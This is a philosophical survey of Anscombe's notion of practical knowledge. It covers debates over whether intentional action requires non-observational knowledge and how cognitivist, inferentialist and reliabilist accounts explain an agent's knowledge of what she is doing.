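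In the chapter *Practical Knowledge* of his later guide to *Intention* (2019), Schwenkler argues that Anscombe meant both kinds of cause. This seems the best reading, since each kind handles a case that the other cannot. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes her movements part of making a soufflé, and it also keeps them on course. This need not conflict with Anscombe's denial that the relation between an intention and its execution is causal, because she was rejecting an inner event that comes first and sets the body moving, not guidance that lasts as long as the action. A follower of Davidson could fairly reply that many causal theorists only ever required an intention that guides the movement throughout, and Schwenkler leaves open whether the two approaches could be combined.

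The guiding role of practical knowledge also helps distinguish it from knowledge of side effects. Someone might object that if practical knowledge is a matter of representing what one is doing, then the man who pumps the poisoned water because it is his job has practical knowledge of poisoning people, since he knows he is doing it. Schwenkler replies that a thought can play different roles. If the man notices that his arm is casting a shadow like a face on the rockery, he does not adjust his pumping to keep the face in place. His knowledge that he is poisoning the household may likewise play no part in guiding his pumping.

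### If nothing gets written

Anscombe's model of practical knowledge is a man who directs the construction of a building that he can't see. He receives no reports and only gives orders, relying on his imagination instead of sight. She admits that his imagination would have to be superhuman. Someone who speculates about how one might build a house can leave many points open, but the director has to settle everything in the right order. "His knowledge of what is done is practical knowledge," she wrote. Özaltun treats this as her definition. The workmen carry the doors and pillars, but the director is the agent because he decides what they do next and what it is for.

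Anscombe answered that the man directing the workmen can say what the house is like, which is the same thing a passer-by could find out by looking. One objection is that he can only say what the house is like if his workmen have obeyed him. She replied with a simpler case, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. People don't normally add "if my intention is getting executed" when they say what they are writing, and Özaltun argues that they needn't. If agents knew only the conditional, they would be like people who imagine a house and by luck have imagined a real one.

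That comparison is a little unfair to the objector, because a director whose workmen have obeyed him for twenty years can reasonably conclude that the house is going up, and is not relying on luck. But his conclusion would rest on their record, so Anscombe could not use it to explain how he knows without evidence.

Anscombe then considers cases where the workmen disobey, or where something is wrong with the chalk and no words appear. The text continues: "And my knowledge would have been the same even if this had happened." Judith Jarvis, reviewing the book in 1959, took this to be Anscombe's own view. On that reading, a woman may know that she is writing on a blackboard even though she has left no mark on it.

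Özaltun argues that the sentence belongs to an imaginary opponent, like those in Wittgenstein's later work. The opponent then asks how this could be knowledge of what happens if it is independent of what happens. Anscombe replies, with an exclamation mark, that knowledge of something that was not the case would be "a funny sort of knowledge", and repeats that the mistake is in the performance. On Özaltun's reading, she means that there is more than one way of failing to know something. A detective lacks knowledge because he gets the facts wrong, and someone with bad chalk lacks it because he isn't writing.

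An exclamation mark is weak evidence, but other passages support Özaltun. Anscombe called the man's statement about the water supply "not true" when there was a hole in the pipe, and she called pressing Button B the "direct falsification" of what the man said. Schwenkler reports Eric Marcus's caveat that in these passages she calls only what people *say* false, and never quite says that their judgment is false. This doesn't seem to save the claim that they know what they are doing, since a person who sincerely says something false does not know it to be true.

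Adrian Haddock instead thinks that Anscombe meant the sentence, but only about an action that is still under way and has hit a temporary problem, since a person can be writing a sentence before they have succeeded in writing it. Özaltun finds this strained, and Haddock's reading does assume that Anscombe is answering an argument she never states.

One could also avoid the problem by denying that agents are trying to describe the world. Marcus has suggested that the judgment "I am writing" represents writing as something *to be done*. In *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment* (2018), he defends the idea that actions are themselves judgments about what to do. If they are, then whatever explains how people know their judgments will also explain how they know their actions. Schwenkler objects that "I am writing" is a perfectly good answer to "Is anyone around here writing?",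 which it could not be if it only expressed a view about what to do. This objection looks decisive against the claim that the judgment describes nothing, but it doesn't rule out a judgment that both describes and endorses an action.

In Schwenkler's view, the "contemplative conception" that Anscombe attacked combines two demands: that knowledge must agree with the facts, and that the facts must come first. She can reject the second demand and still accept that nobody knows what is not so. In some actions, saying something even makes it true. If a guest admires my vase and I say "It's yours!", I thereby give it to them. But Anscombe pointed out that this is possible only because property is conventional. Writing on a blackboard also takes a physical act, which can fail if something goes wrong with the chalk.

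Requiring the knowledge to be true leaves another puzzle. The woman at the blackboard has the same intention and the same confidence whether or not the chalk works. If she knows only when it works, her knowledge seems to consist of a state of mind plus luck. McDowell insists that such knowledge must be true, yet he has written that the state of her practical intellect is the same in both cases and that the difference lies in whether the words get written. Schwenkler points out that this is odd coming from McDowell, who has argued for decades that seeing something does not consist of a mental state shared with merely seeming to see it, plus a further fact about the world.

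Frost (2018), in *A metaphysics for practical knowledge*, agrees that Anscombe did not make practical knowledge independent of what the agent actually does. Frost explains this by the nature of mistakes in performance and, more generally, of capacities and their exercise. An earlier dissertation by Frost, *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012), also dealt with fallible capacities. Spelling shows the appeal of this approach. When a good speller slips, we understand the slip as a defective use of the ability to spell, and we don't think of correct spelling as the same mental act plus luck. So someone could say that the woman with working chalk knows what she is writing by successfully exercising a capacity, and that an agent who fails falls short of this. Frost concludes that practical knowledge shares features with both knowing how to do things and knowing facts, but deserves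 a category of its own.

Ometto and Miltenburg (2024), in *The factivity of practical knowledge*, also hold that practical knowledge must be true, but they criticise some recent defenders of this view for borrowing from replies to scepticism, which try to show that we can know things by perception although our senses sometimes deceive us. Ometto and Miltenburg think the defence should instead be based on the practical character of the knowledge. The two cases do differ, because a person taken in by an illusion has to correct a belief, while the woman with bad chalk has to rewrite her sentence. But how she would correct a failure doesn't yet show whether she knew what she was doing when she succeeded, if the chalk was of a kind that often fails.

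### Knowing by watching one's own work

Schwenkler's 2015 paper argues that Anscombe assumed too readily that human practical knowledge is like God's. God, as Aquinas conceives of him, creates the matter of things as well as their form, so he can know what he makes just by knowing his own plans. Human beings work with material they did not make, such as chalk, eggs and pipes, and it may not behave as they expect. Schwenkler uses the man at the pump to show where the comparison fails.

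Suppose the pipe to the house is unreliable but happens to be working today. Or suppose there are two identical pumps, only one of which supplies the house, and the man has noticed only that one and started pumping. In either case he is replenishing the water supply, means to, and would change what he was doing if he learned that he was failing. Schwenkler says the man is replenishing the supply intentionally but does not know that he is replenishing it. Schwenkler does not require certainty, since he allows that if nine pumps out of ten supplied the house, a man who had picked one of the nine might know. Some critics reply that the luck that prevents the man from knowing also makes his action less intentional. This dispute depends on how much control intentional action requires.

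Suppose the man has a gauge that shows how much poison is in the household's water. He has heard that the pipe is often broken, so he watches the gauge as he pumps and sees the level rising. He knows that he is replenishing the supply *because he can see that he is*, yet he uses this knowledge to decide whether to keep pumping, try another pump or look for a leak. The knowledge concerns something in his power, and he wants it in order to do that thing. By the tests that Schwenkler found in Aquinas, the knowledge is practical, although it rests on perception.

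Anscombe anticipated this objection. She granted that anyone who does or directs something uses their senses the whole time, but said that there are then "two knowledges". Practical knowledge is the account the agent could give of what they are doing without appealing to observation, and speculative knowledge is an account of what is happening to the material. Schwenkler replies that the two can't be separated in this case, because the man doesn't know that he is replenishing the supply unless he knows that water is getting through the pipe, which he can learn only from the gauge.

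Kevin Falvey defends Anscombe by comparing the role of perception in action with its role in mathematics. A mathematician needs her eyes to follow a written proof, but what she sees on the page is not one of the premises. Similarly, our senses may enable us to know what we are doing without being our grounds for believing it. This is plausible for someone writing a letter with a good pen, but much less so for the man with the gauge, who would mention the gauge if asked how he knew. Falvey himself concedes that agents in difficult or unfamiliar conditions may need support from observation. Thompson suggests instead that people learn through perception what they *have done*, and know without it what they *are doing*. However, the man checks the gauge to find out whether any water is getting through now, not whether he has finished.

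Schwenkler still hopes to keep a sense in which agents never *observe* their own actions. He borrows it from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who thought that an observer lets an event take its own course and waits to see what it will reveal. The man at the pump is not watching in this way, since he is trying to make the needle go up. This distinguishes him from a bystander who reads the same gauge. But he still has to look, so this is not what Anscombe meant when she said that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing.

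If Schwenkler is right, the director who can't see his building is a poor model for human practical knowledge. A site manager who walks round every morning, finds a wall out of line and has it rebuilt knows what he is doing better than the director does, and his knowledge does more to get the house built.

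## The knowledge requirement and the arguments for it

The man who watches his gauge knows by looking that he is replenishing the water supply. Whether he is a problem for Anscombe depends on exactly what she claimed. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, quotes a summary in which she places intentional actions among the events in a man's life that are "known to him not just because he observes them". This is weaker than "without observation", because it allows him to know them partly by observation. Most readers take her to have meant the stronger claim, which Kelley (2024), in *Separating Action and Knowledge*, calls the Knowledge Thesis: while doing A intentionally, one knows without observation that one is doing A.

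### Six versions

Philosophers have strengthened this claim in one respect and weakened it in several others. The main versions hold that a person does A intentionally only if they

- know without observation that they are doing A;
- know that they are doing A intentionally;
- know that they are doing A;
- are in a position to know that they are doing A;
- know some description of what they are doing;
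- know that they are trying to do A.

The order is roughly from strong to weak. Knowing without observation that one is doing A and knowing that one is doing A intentionally both include knowing that one is doing A, but neither includes the other.

Kelley counts Sebastian Rödl, Thompson, Newstead and Stuart Hampshire, who published a similar view in 1959, among the defenders of Anscombe's thesis in its original form or a stronger one. If the thesis is true, the man who relies on his gauge is not replenishing the supply intentionally. That is hard to accept, since he is trying to replenish it and is succeeding.

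Pavese (2022), in *Practical Knowledge First*, reports that philosophers commonly require someone who does A intentionally to know that they are doing A *intentionally*, and she cites Newstead, Rödl and Schwenkler. She requires only that they know they are doing A. She wants to define intentional action in terms of knowledge, and the definition would be circular if the agent had to know that they were acting intentionally. The stronger requirement also seems to imply that a dog can't search for its bone intentionally unless it has the concept of an intentional action. Pavese's version, which is the plain knowledge requirement, leaves open how the agent knows. It still rules out Davidson's example, in which a man intentionally makes ten carbon copies while doubting that they are all coming through.

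Pavese also offers a weaker version of the requirement for people who act out of habit without forming a belief about what they are doing, such as someone driving home on autopilot. They need only be *in a position to know*, which means that if they did believe they were driving home, they would know it. This doesn't help with the carbon copier, because if he simply made up his mind that he was making ten copies, he would be right but still wouldn't know it.

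The carbon copier does know that he is writing and that he is pressing hard. According to Kelley, Davidson was among those who thought it enough for agents to know what they are doing under some such description. Setiya's position in *Reasons without Rationalism* is weaker still, because it requires only belief. He holds that whenever people act intentionally, they believe they are doing at least one of the things they are doing intentionally, and this must be more than merely trying. Metapsychology's review of the book doubts that even this is obviously true. Lilian O'Brien, in *Practical Understanding*, points out a problem with retreating to "pressing hard". If asked what he is doing, the man will say that he is making handouts rather than give the description he can be sure of, since it would be rather unhelpful to say that he was pressing on some paper.

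The last version requires only that agents know what they are trying or intending to do. Özaltun regards this as a retreat to "something inner", and attributes it to O'Shaughnessy, who holds that the agent's special knowledge is of trying, and to Paul Grice and Sarah Paul, who hold that it is of intending. This version avoids nearly all the counterexamples, because people can know that they are trying to do something even when they fail. But it no longer requires the man at the pump to know he is pumping, and that requirement is what made Anscombe's view interesting.

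One can also keep the original wording and allow exceptions, as Kelley says Velleman, Falvey and Schwenkler do. This may fit Anscombe's approach better than it seems to. Holton says that in relating the three uses of "intention", Anscombe cared about the core of a practice and why its parts tend to go together, and much less about odd cases. If she thought of knowledge in the same way, a few agents who act intentionally without knowing it would not have troubled her much, though they would still show that knowledge is not strictly a requirement.

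### Being aware and knowing

Kelley asks defenders of the requirement three questions. Why think that people who act intentionally always believe they are doing what they are doing? Why think that anything supports this belief? And why think that the support is always strong enough to make the belief knowledge? She thinks that defenders have mostly addressed the first two questions and neglected the third.

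Anscombe's own argument relies on her test that an action is intentional only if the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the agent can truly say "I was not aware I was doing that". Someone who doesn't know that they are doing A can truly say this, so nobody does A intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Frey emphasises that the requirement first comes up as something we find by looking at how people ask for and give reasons, not as a theory about the mind.

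The doubtful step is the one from not knowing to not being aware. Anscombe seems to have treated them as the same. In the text the agent says "I was not aware", but in her table of contents the reply is "I did not know I was doing that". The difference doesn't matter in her examples, since a man who has no idea that the plank belongs to Smith is neither aware nor knows that he is sawing Smith's plank. But people can be well aware of what they are doing without knowing that they are doing it. If we ask the man making ten carbon copies why he is making them, he will tell us who they are for. He may add that he isn't sure they are all coming through, but he won't say that he was unaware of making them. The man who happened to choose the only pump that supplies the house will also readily explain why he is replenishing the supply, although on Schwenkler's view he does not know that he is.

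So people reject the question when it had not occurred to them that they were doing the thing. A defender of the knowledge requirement could say that the carbon copier has answered a different question, about why he is *trying* to make ten copies. Perhaps he has, but we would need an independent reason to interpret his answer that way, and the practice of asking "Why?" doesn't seem to supply one. Anscombe's argument makes a good case that acting intentionally requires some awareness of what one is doing, but it does not show that this awareness must be knowledge.

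### Acting for a reason

Setiya's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention reconstructs another argument from Anscombe and Hampshire. To act for a reason, in the sense in which people do and other animals perhaps do not, is to know an explanation of what one is doing that mentions the reason. Nobody can know why they are doing something unless they know that they are doing it. Vashti, for example, could not know that she is cracking an egg to make a soufflé without knowing that she is cracking an egg. So whoever acts for a reason knows what they are doing.

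Knowing why one is doing something plainly entails knowing that one is doing it. The claim that acting for a reason consists partly in *knowing* an explanation is much more contentious. It would explain why we ask the agent "Why?" and expect them to have the answer already. It also offers a way to unite the uses of "intention", since an intention in action would include a belief about what one is doing and why, and an intention for the future a belief about what one is going to do and why. But a causal theorist can explain acting for a reason without requiring such knowledge or belief. Davidson's Larry no doubt knows that he is going to the barber for a haircut, but on Davidson's account this knowledge is not part of what it is to go for that reason.

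In *Explaining Action* (2003), Setiya claims that people who act for a reason *take* that reason to explain what they are doing, but need not think the reason justifies it. One can take something to be so without knowing it, so the claim supports at most a requirement of belief. Using it to argue for a knowledge requirement also risks circularity, because Setiya defends the claim by saying that we need it to explain the place of practical knowledge in intentional action. Anyone who accepts it for that reason has already assumed that knowledge has such a place.

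The argument also fails to cover everything people do intentionally. Someone who doodles for no particular reason has no reason to cite in an explanation. Anscombe held that the question "Why?" still applies to a person who answers "I don't know why I did it", and that person does not know the explanation. O'Brien describes Anna, who crosses the kitchen, takes hold of the fridge door and begins to open it, then realises that she can't remember what she wanted. Anna seems to be opening the fridge intentionally, and she knows that she is opening it, but she doesn't know what for. A defender could answer that she still knows some of her reasons, since she knows that she reached for the handle in order to open the door. That seems right about Anna, but it doesn't address the doodler.

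### The agent's conception of the action

If practical knowledge is the formal cause of an intentional action, as many readers think Anscombe meant, the knowledge requirement follows almost at once. On this view, a person's movements are a case of intentionally doing A because the person conceives of them as doing A, and this conception is knowledge. Without that knowledge, the movements would not be that intentional action.

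Anscombe's contrast between a burning stove and a man paying his gas bill shows why the agent's conception matters. A stove can burn without any idea of what it is doing, but someone who pushes money across a counter with no idea that there is a bill is not intentionally paying one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Anscombe apparently also held that some things, perhaps including paying, hiring and marrying, can only be done intentionally. Setiya replies that people can do these unintentionally too. Even if he is right, a man can't pay his gas bill *intentionally* without some conception of paying it.

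However, a conception of what one is doing need not amount to knowledge. A man might post a cheque to the gas company with good reason to fear that his account is empty, when in fact his wages have just gone in. He thinks of what he is doing as paying his gas bill, he arranges his movements accordingly, and he does pay it. He doesn't know that he is paying the bill, but his conception gives his action its form just as well as it would if he had checked his balance.

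Rödl, McDowell and Marcus would resist the idea that an agent has a conception which may or may not turn out to be knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares their view to the view that knowledge is basic and mere belief is a defective form of it. On their view, acting intentionally is basic, and merely intending is what remains when the action fails. The successful agent's intention is itself knowledge, not a plan that the world happens to fit. The entry asks how intending, which is a state, could be a form of action, which unfolds over time. I find the man with the cheque a more direct difficulty. He pays on purpose, so he doesn't merely intend to pay, yet he lacks the knowledge that successful agents are supposed to have. One could insist that he isn't paying intentionally, but that would make the knowledge requirement a premise of the argument rather than its conclusion.

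Newstead thinks that philosophers often reject Anscombe's claim because they read it against the background of the causal theory, and that it becomes plausible once we explain actions by their ends and the agent's practical reasoning. This may well explain why Davidson's followers find the formal argument so unconvincing. But the man with the cheque has an end and has reasoned correctly about how to achieve it. He still lacks adequate grounds for thinking that the payment will go through, and more reasoning about means and ends would not supply them.

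### The clown and the klutz

Pavese starts from pairs of people who do the same thing, one intentionally and the other not. In an example she takes from Gilbert Ryle, a clown tumbles for an audience, and a klutz trips and tumbles in the same way. In another, she imagines giving her five-year-old niece the colours of Jackson Pollock's drip painting *Free Form* (1946). Pollock, on one reconstruction, painted the canvas red and then flung and dripped black and white paint over it. The niece drips paint at random and by luck produces an identical picture. She may be moving her brush intentionally, but she isn't intentionally producing that pattern. In both pairs, only the person who acts intentionally knows what they are doing, and Pavese concludes that this knowledge is at least part of what makes the difference.

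But the people in each pair differ in several ways at once. The clown knows that he is tumbling, but he also means to tumble, is good at it and controls how he falls. Ryle himself used the example to make a point about skill. To find out how much the knowledge contributes, we have to vary it separately, and Pavese does this in one direction, by adding knowledge where it was missing. Suppose the klutz realises with dismay, halfway down, that he is falling. He and the clown then both know that they are tumbling, but only the clown is doing it intentionally. Likewise, if somebody shows the niece *Free Form* while she is at work, she may realise that she is painting something very like it, but this doesn't make the likeness intentional. So the knowledge is not sufficient for acting intentionally, though the requirement is only that it is necessary.

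Pavese rejects the proposal that the agent has to know what they are doing by using their know-how. In Pavese's counterexample, an unlucky clown is hurrying down a staircase to the stage when he stumbles over his long trousers. He has practised tumbling so often that his skill as a clown lets him recognise at once that he is tumbling. Yet he isn't tumbling intentionally, because he lacks an intention in action. Pavese therefore proposes that to do A intentionally, the agent must know that they are doing something *in order to* do A. A clown tumbling on stage knows that he is moving his legs in order to tumble, but the clown on the stairs can't know this about himself, because it isn't true.

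This proposal gives the right answer about all these people, but it makes knowledge seem unnecessary. The clown on stage is moving his legs in order to tumble and the clown on the stairs is not, which is enough to tell them apart whether or not either of them knows it. To show that knowledge is also needed, Pavese would have to consider somebody who tumbles on purpose and with skill but doesn't know that he is tumbling, and persuade us that he is not tumbling intentionally. None of the pairs contains such a person. Kelley makes a similar complaint about an argument by Beddor and Pavese that ties knowledge to control. Examples in which intentional action and knowledge occur together are good evidence that they *often* do, but critics have described cases in which one seems to occur without the other, and an explanation has to fit those too.

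### Understanding what one is doing

O'Brien thinks the debate concentrates too much on knowledge. She argues that when agents are functioning well, their special relation to their own actions involves understanding those actions, which is more than knowing what they are doing.

O'Brien compares two people watching a basketball player take a free throw. One is a devoted fan. The other has never seen the game before, but someone has told him that the player is taking a free throw and that this may help her team win. He knows what she is doing and why. But when she kisses a small crucifix, he can't tell whether this is part of taking a free throw, and when the ball bounces on the rim, he doesn't know whether she wanted that. The fan can tell what is part of the throw and what isn't, and can see how one thing depends on another. O'Brien holds that agents ordinarily understand their own actions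 in this way, because their plans set standards for what they do. Suppose someone asks a woman why she is picking up her car keys, and then questions her reasons. She has ready answers that fit together. She is driving to the store because she needs milk for breakfast, and she is driving despite the bad traffic because she has hurt her foot and can't walk.

Anna at the fridge has lost this kind of understanding. She may have come to check the door's seal, which has been giving trouble, in which case she ought to pull slowly and feel for resistance. Or she may just want milk. Knowing that she is opening the door doesn't help her decide how to open it or what to do next.

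O'Brien takes no position on whether intentional action requires knowledge, and her thesis concerns only agents who are functioning well. If Anna is still opening the door intentionally, then acting intentionally doesn't require fully understanding one's action. But O'Brien's proposal weakens the case for the knowledge requirement, because it suggests another explanation of why agents can usually answer the question "Why?", namely that they understand what they are doing. The carbon copier can say what the copies are for, why he is pressing so hard and what he will do if the last sheet is blank. He understands very well what he is doing without knowing that he is making ten copies. He could hardly understand it, though, if he didn't know that he was doing anything at all, so the proposal fits well with the view that agents must know what they are doing under some description.

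O'Brien also thinks that understanding reduces the pressure to say that agents know their actions without observation. Philosophers worry that if I learned what I was doing by watching myself, I would always know it slightly late, and with no more authority than anyone else watching. But when the carbon copier lifts the corner of the pile to look at the tenth sheet, he is looking for something in particular, and he knows what finding it would mean for his handouts. A colleague at his shoulder sees the same faint marks but may have no idea why they matter. The copier's advantage comes from understanding the marks, so he can have it even though he had to look.

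## Explanations of how an agent could know without evidence

A man who is unsure whether ten copies are coming through has good reason to look. People are usually more certain of what they are doing. Suppose Ruth has run out of bread and decides to walk to the shop. If anyone asks, she can immediately say that she is going there, without consulting her past behaviour or checking which way she is walking. If what she says expresses knowledge, we can ask what entitles her to it.

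Paul Grice raised the difficulty in his 1971 lecture "Intention and Uncertainty". He thought that people who say they intend to do something imply that they don't doubt they will do it. Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, quotes his example of a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that the police will be questioning him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. His friend protests that he should have said he intended to go *if* he wasn't in prison. So intending to do something seems to involve believing that one will do it. But if wanting bread led Ruth to believe that the shop was open, that would be wishful thinking. When she decides to go, wanting to go likewise leads her to believe that she will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, Grice complained that this would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

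An explanation of Ruth's knowledge would satisfy Anscombe only if it did not depend on her perceiving her walk or inferring it from evidence. Ruth may have learned where the shop is by going there last week, but she must be able to know without evidence that she is on her way there now.

### Inferring the action from the intention

Grice himself thought that Ruth has evidence. She infers that she will walk to the shop from her knowledge that she wills to and is able to. The willing can't include the belief that she will, because the willing is one of the grounds for that belief. But Grice also held that nobody intends to do something without believing that they will, so he took intending to consist of willing plus the inferred belief.

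Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, shows that this is too broad. In his example, an employee longs to scold his badly behaved boss but is too prudent to plan on it. He knows that he has little self-control and concludes, from the strength of the urge, that he will eventually do it. He has the desire and has inferred the belief from it, but he only expects to scold his boss and doesn't intend to.

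Sarah Paul keeps Grice's inference but drops his claim that intending requires belief. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Alienation or Regress*, sets out her account in two stages. Ruth first knows that she intends to walk to the shop, through the special access that people have to their own minds. She then reasons roughly as follows:

- I intend to walk to the shop.
- If I intend to walk to the shop, then in these circumstances I am walking there, or will do so.
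- So I am walking to the shop, or will do so.

The circumstances include Ruth's ability to walk, the absence of obstacles and her record of doing what she intends. Paul adds that many descriptions of actions are true largely because the agent intends them, which makes the conditional premise easier to know. Paul can say that Ruth never notices herself reasoning like this because such inferences are often fast, automatic and unconscious.

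This account fully answers the charge of wishful thinking. It also explains why Davidson's carbon copier doesn't know that he is making ten copies, since he can't assume that his intention will succeed. Setiya objects that people can always fail to draw an inference, so the account can't explain why everyone who acts intentionally believes that they are doing so. Paul replies that not everyone who acts intentionally has this belief. But although Ruth needn't look at anything, she infers what she is doing from evidence about herself. Her knowledge is therefore not "without observation" in Anscombe's sense, which was meant to exclude inference too.

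Piñeros Glasscock's more serious objection concerns how Ruth knows the conditional premise. Suppose she accepts it simply because she has generally done what she intended. Then, Piñeros Glasscock argues, she is treating her walk as already settled, like the warming of a room by a fire, when it is still up to her. The fire will warm the room unless somebody interferes, but Ruth won't get to the shop unless she goes. An addict who predicts that she will smoke today may know that she will, but only as a spectator of herself. The same is true of Moria, who writes each decision in a diary and treats the entries as irrevocable commands. When asked what she is doing today, she reads her diary and reasons that she always does what it says.

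Ruth might instead accept the premise because she is going to carry out her intention. But carrying out an intention to walk to the shop seems to be the same as walking to the shop. In that case she has assumed what she was supposed to infer. If carrying out the intention is a separate intentional action, she needs another inference to know about that one, and so on without end.

The circle and the regress seem to rule out the second way of knowing the premise, but an inferentialist can defend the first. Ruth can know from experience that she usually does what she decides to do, and also know that this is because she usually still thinks it worth doing. She can use this record without thinking that the matter is out of her control. Piñeros Glasscock admits that ordinary people who check a calendar to see what they have planned are not spectators of themselves, provided they still regard the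 decision as up to them. This suggests that Moria is alienated because she obeys her diary like an order, not because she draws inferences from it.

Paul could also say that knowledge of our actions only *seems* to be a participant's knowledge, because the inference is so quick. Piñeros Glasscock has a good reply. When I go running with a friend and decide to turn left, I may conclude just as quickly and unconsciously that she will turn left too, but her turning doesn't seem up to me.

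### Beliefs that make themselves true

Cognitivists about intention hold that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one is doing it or will do it. On this view, Ruth has the belief as soon as she has the intention, so she doesn't need to infer it. Cognitivists still have to explain why she is entitled to hold it.

David Velleman proposed in 1989 that an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, is motivated by a desire for that fulfilment, and represents itself as an expectation of this kind. He thought that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. Once Ruth expects to walk to the shop, this desire gives her a motive to walk there, because doing so makes her expectation correct. Velleman later replaced that general desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own wishes. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton, 2009)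 describes an insomniac who lies awake because he believes that he won't sleep, and who knows that this is why. His belief fulfils itself, but under Velleman's condition about motivation, he intends to stay awake only if he holds the belief because he wants to stay awake.

Velleman admits that Ruth lacks sufficient evidence before she decides. But as soon as she has formed the expectation, she is aware of it and of her inclination to act on it, and this is good evidence that she will go. Gilbert Harman had similarly suggested in 1976 that we may adopt a belief ahead of the evidence, provided we know that it will turn out true and that we will have enough evidence for it once we adopt it. Unlike a wishful thinker, a person who does this is not believing something regardless of the facts.

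On Velleman's account, Ruth comes to know what she is doing without observation or inference, but her belief is justified by evidence about her own psychology. Her knowledge is therefore only partly non-observational in Anscombe's sense. Velleman also regards practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning, whereas Anscombe thought the two differed in form.

Michael Bratman objects that a general tendency to fulfil our expectations would make us fulfil too many of them. Suppose Ruth expects to trip over the step outside the shop. If she is disposed to make her expectations about herself come true, she should be as strongly moved to trip as to walk. Velleman can say that her expectation of tripping is not an intention, since no desire to trip lies behind it. This explains why Ruth doesn't intend to trip, but not why her expectation gives her no inclination to trip. He could say that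 it does give her an inclination, which her wish to stay upright easily outweighs, but people who expect to trip don't usually seem to have any inclination to do so.

Other cognitivists avoid this problem by giving up the general tendency. In his later work, Harman took an intention to be a belief with its own power to guide action through practical thought. Setiya's view is similar. Holmen (2011), in *Ethics and the Nature of Action*, explains that on Setiya's view an intention is a "desire-like belief" about what one is doing and why. Ruth believes that she is hereby walking to the shop because she has no bread, and this belief keeps her walking. Her belief about the step has no such power. This still leaves open why some beliefs have this power and others lack it.

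Rae Langton raises a different worry in *Intention as Faith* (2004), using William James's example of a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never attempted anything like it and has no evidence that he can do it, but he will make it across if he is confident and fall if he doubts himself. His wish to get across leads him to believe that he will, and the belief makes itself true. If that is enough to justify Ruth's belief, it seems to justify the climber's too, although his looks like an act of faith.

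It is also doubtful that people can form beliefs this way. Holton's notes illustrate Langton's worry with a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. You know that any belief you form about the colour will be true, but it is hard to see how you could form one. Wanting the card to be red doesn't seem to help. Velleman could insist that a person who knew that believing would ensure success would have adequate evidence, at least after forming the belief. That may be right about the climber, but the card example suggests that Ruth doesn't make up her mind this way. She has no trouble forming a belief about where she is going, because she can decide to go there and she knows how to walk.

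### Knowing how and reliably succeeding

Setiya uses know-how to explain the difference between Ruth and the climber. He accepts that we generally need prior evidence for our beliefs, but thinks the beliefs involved in intending can be exempt when we know how to do what we intend. If Ruth knows how to walk to the shop, her arrival and the truth of her belief that she is going are both to her credit, not luck. The climber doesn't know how to make his leap, so he isn't entitled to believe that he will make it.

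Ruth doesn't infer that she is walking to the shop from the fact that she knows how to. That would be a poor argument. Her know-how entitles her to the belief without being evidence for it. So on Setiya's account, her knowledge of what she is doing is non-observational in Anscombe's sense, even if she learned the way by following a map.

Critics can object that knowing how to do something doesn't ensure that one will manage it today. A flood may have closed the only road to the shop. Or Ruth may be prone to forget her errands, in which case her skill at walking doesn't entitle her to be sure that she will run this one. Setiya can reply that a capacity can give us knowledge even if circumstances sometimes prevent it from doing so. He compares the will to perception, which is a capacity for knowledge even though fog and bad light interfere with it. He also weakened the claim about belief, so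 that someone who forms an intention need only become more confident than they would otherwise have been. These moves are sensible, but they mean that know-how explains Ruth's knowledge only when conditions are favourable, and she may have had to look to find out that they are.

A reliabilist explains the same knowledge without a special exemption. On this approach, which Newstead and Velleman have both used, Ruth knows that she is walking to the shop if her intention to do so reliably leads to her doing it. She doesn't need to infer anything or know that the intention is reliable. So her knowledge is non-observational in Anscombe's sense, but it isn't distinctively practical, because someone who reliably forecast their own sneezes could know about them in the same way.

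Suppose, however, that James's climber is a superb natural jumper and doesn't know it. His intentions to jump would reliably succeed, so the theory implies that he knows he will get across, even though from his own point of view he is taking a wild risk. Reliabilists usually accept such results. A small child can know by looking that there is a dog in the room without knowing whether eyesight is reliable, so perhaps the climber can know that he will cross the gap. But unlike the child, who has no reason to distrust her eyes, the climber has good reason to hesitate.

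Reliability also depends on how we describe the intention. Ruth may nearly always reach the shop when she sets out for it, but often forget to go when she has planned to stop there on the way home from work. A reliabilist has to say which of these success rates determines whether she knows. It seems natural here to use the rate for the more specific description, and to conclude that she knows she is going to the shop when she sets out from home but not when she makes plans in the morning.

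### From what one is doing to what one will do

Levy thinks this difference between present and future is a problem for cognitivism. Cognitivists often argue for their view by saying that it explains how people know what they are doing. But they give the same account of intentions for the future and intentions in action, so their explanation implies that people also know what they *will* do, which Levy finds implausible. Ruth may intend on Monday to walk to the shop on Saturday, but she has five days to forget, dither or change her mind. Neither Velleman's self-supporting evidence nor Setiya's know-how prevents any of these.

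Levy argues that knowledge of what one is doing is more secure than knowledge of what one will do, because of how we describe actions in progress. Someone reading the newspaper on the sofa may be making bread, if the dough is rising. Ruth may be walking to the shop even while she takes a detour in the opposite direction, and if she turns back at the corner, she was still walking there. So her belief that she is walking to the shop could not easily have been false, unlike her belief that she will get there. Levy concludes that these features of present action explain practical knowledge better than cognitivism does.

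Some of Anscombe's followers go further and say that intending to walk to the shop is enough to be on one's way there. Ruth's belief that she is walking there would then be self-verifying. But if she can't be wrong, this view is close to the claim that she "does" whatever she thinks she is doing, which Anscombe rejected.

A cognitivist might limit the view to intentions in action. Levy replies that they would then lose the view's main attraction, which is that belief unites the different uses of "intention". They would also find it harder to explain why it is irrational to intend two things one believes one can't both do, because many such intentions are about the future. A better reply for the cognitivist is that we often know what will happen even though it might not. Levy's own example is knowing that one's spouse will be home around seven, although someone might steal the car. Levy accepts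 this and allows that someone on the way to the cafeteria may know they will have soup, but denies that someone who plans to revisit a café when they are next in Paris knows they will. Levy thinks it would be ad hoc to say that we have practical foreknowledge only in the safer cases.

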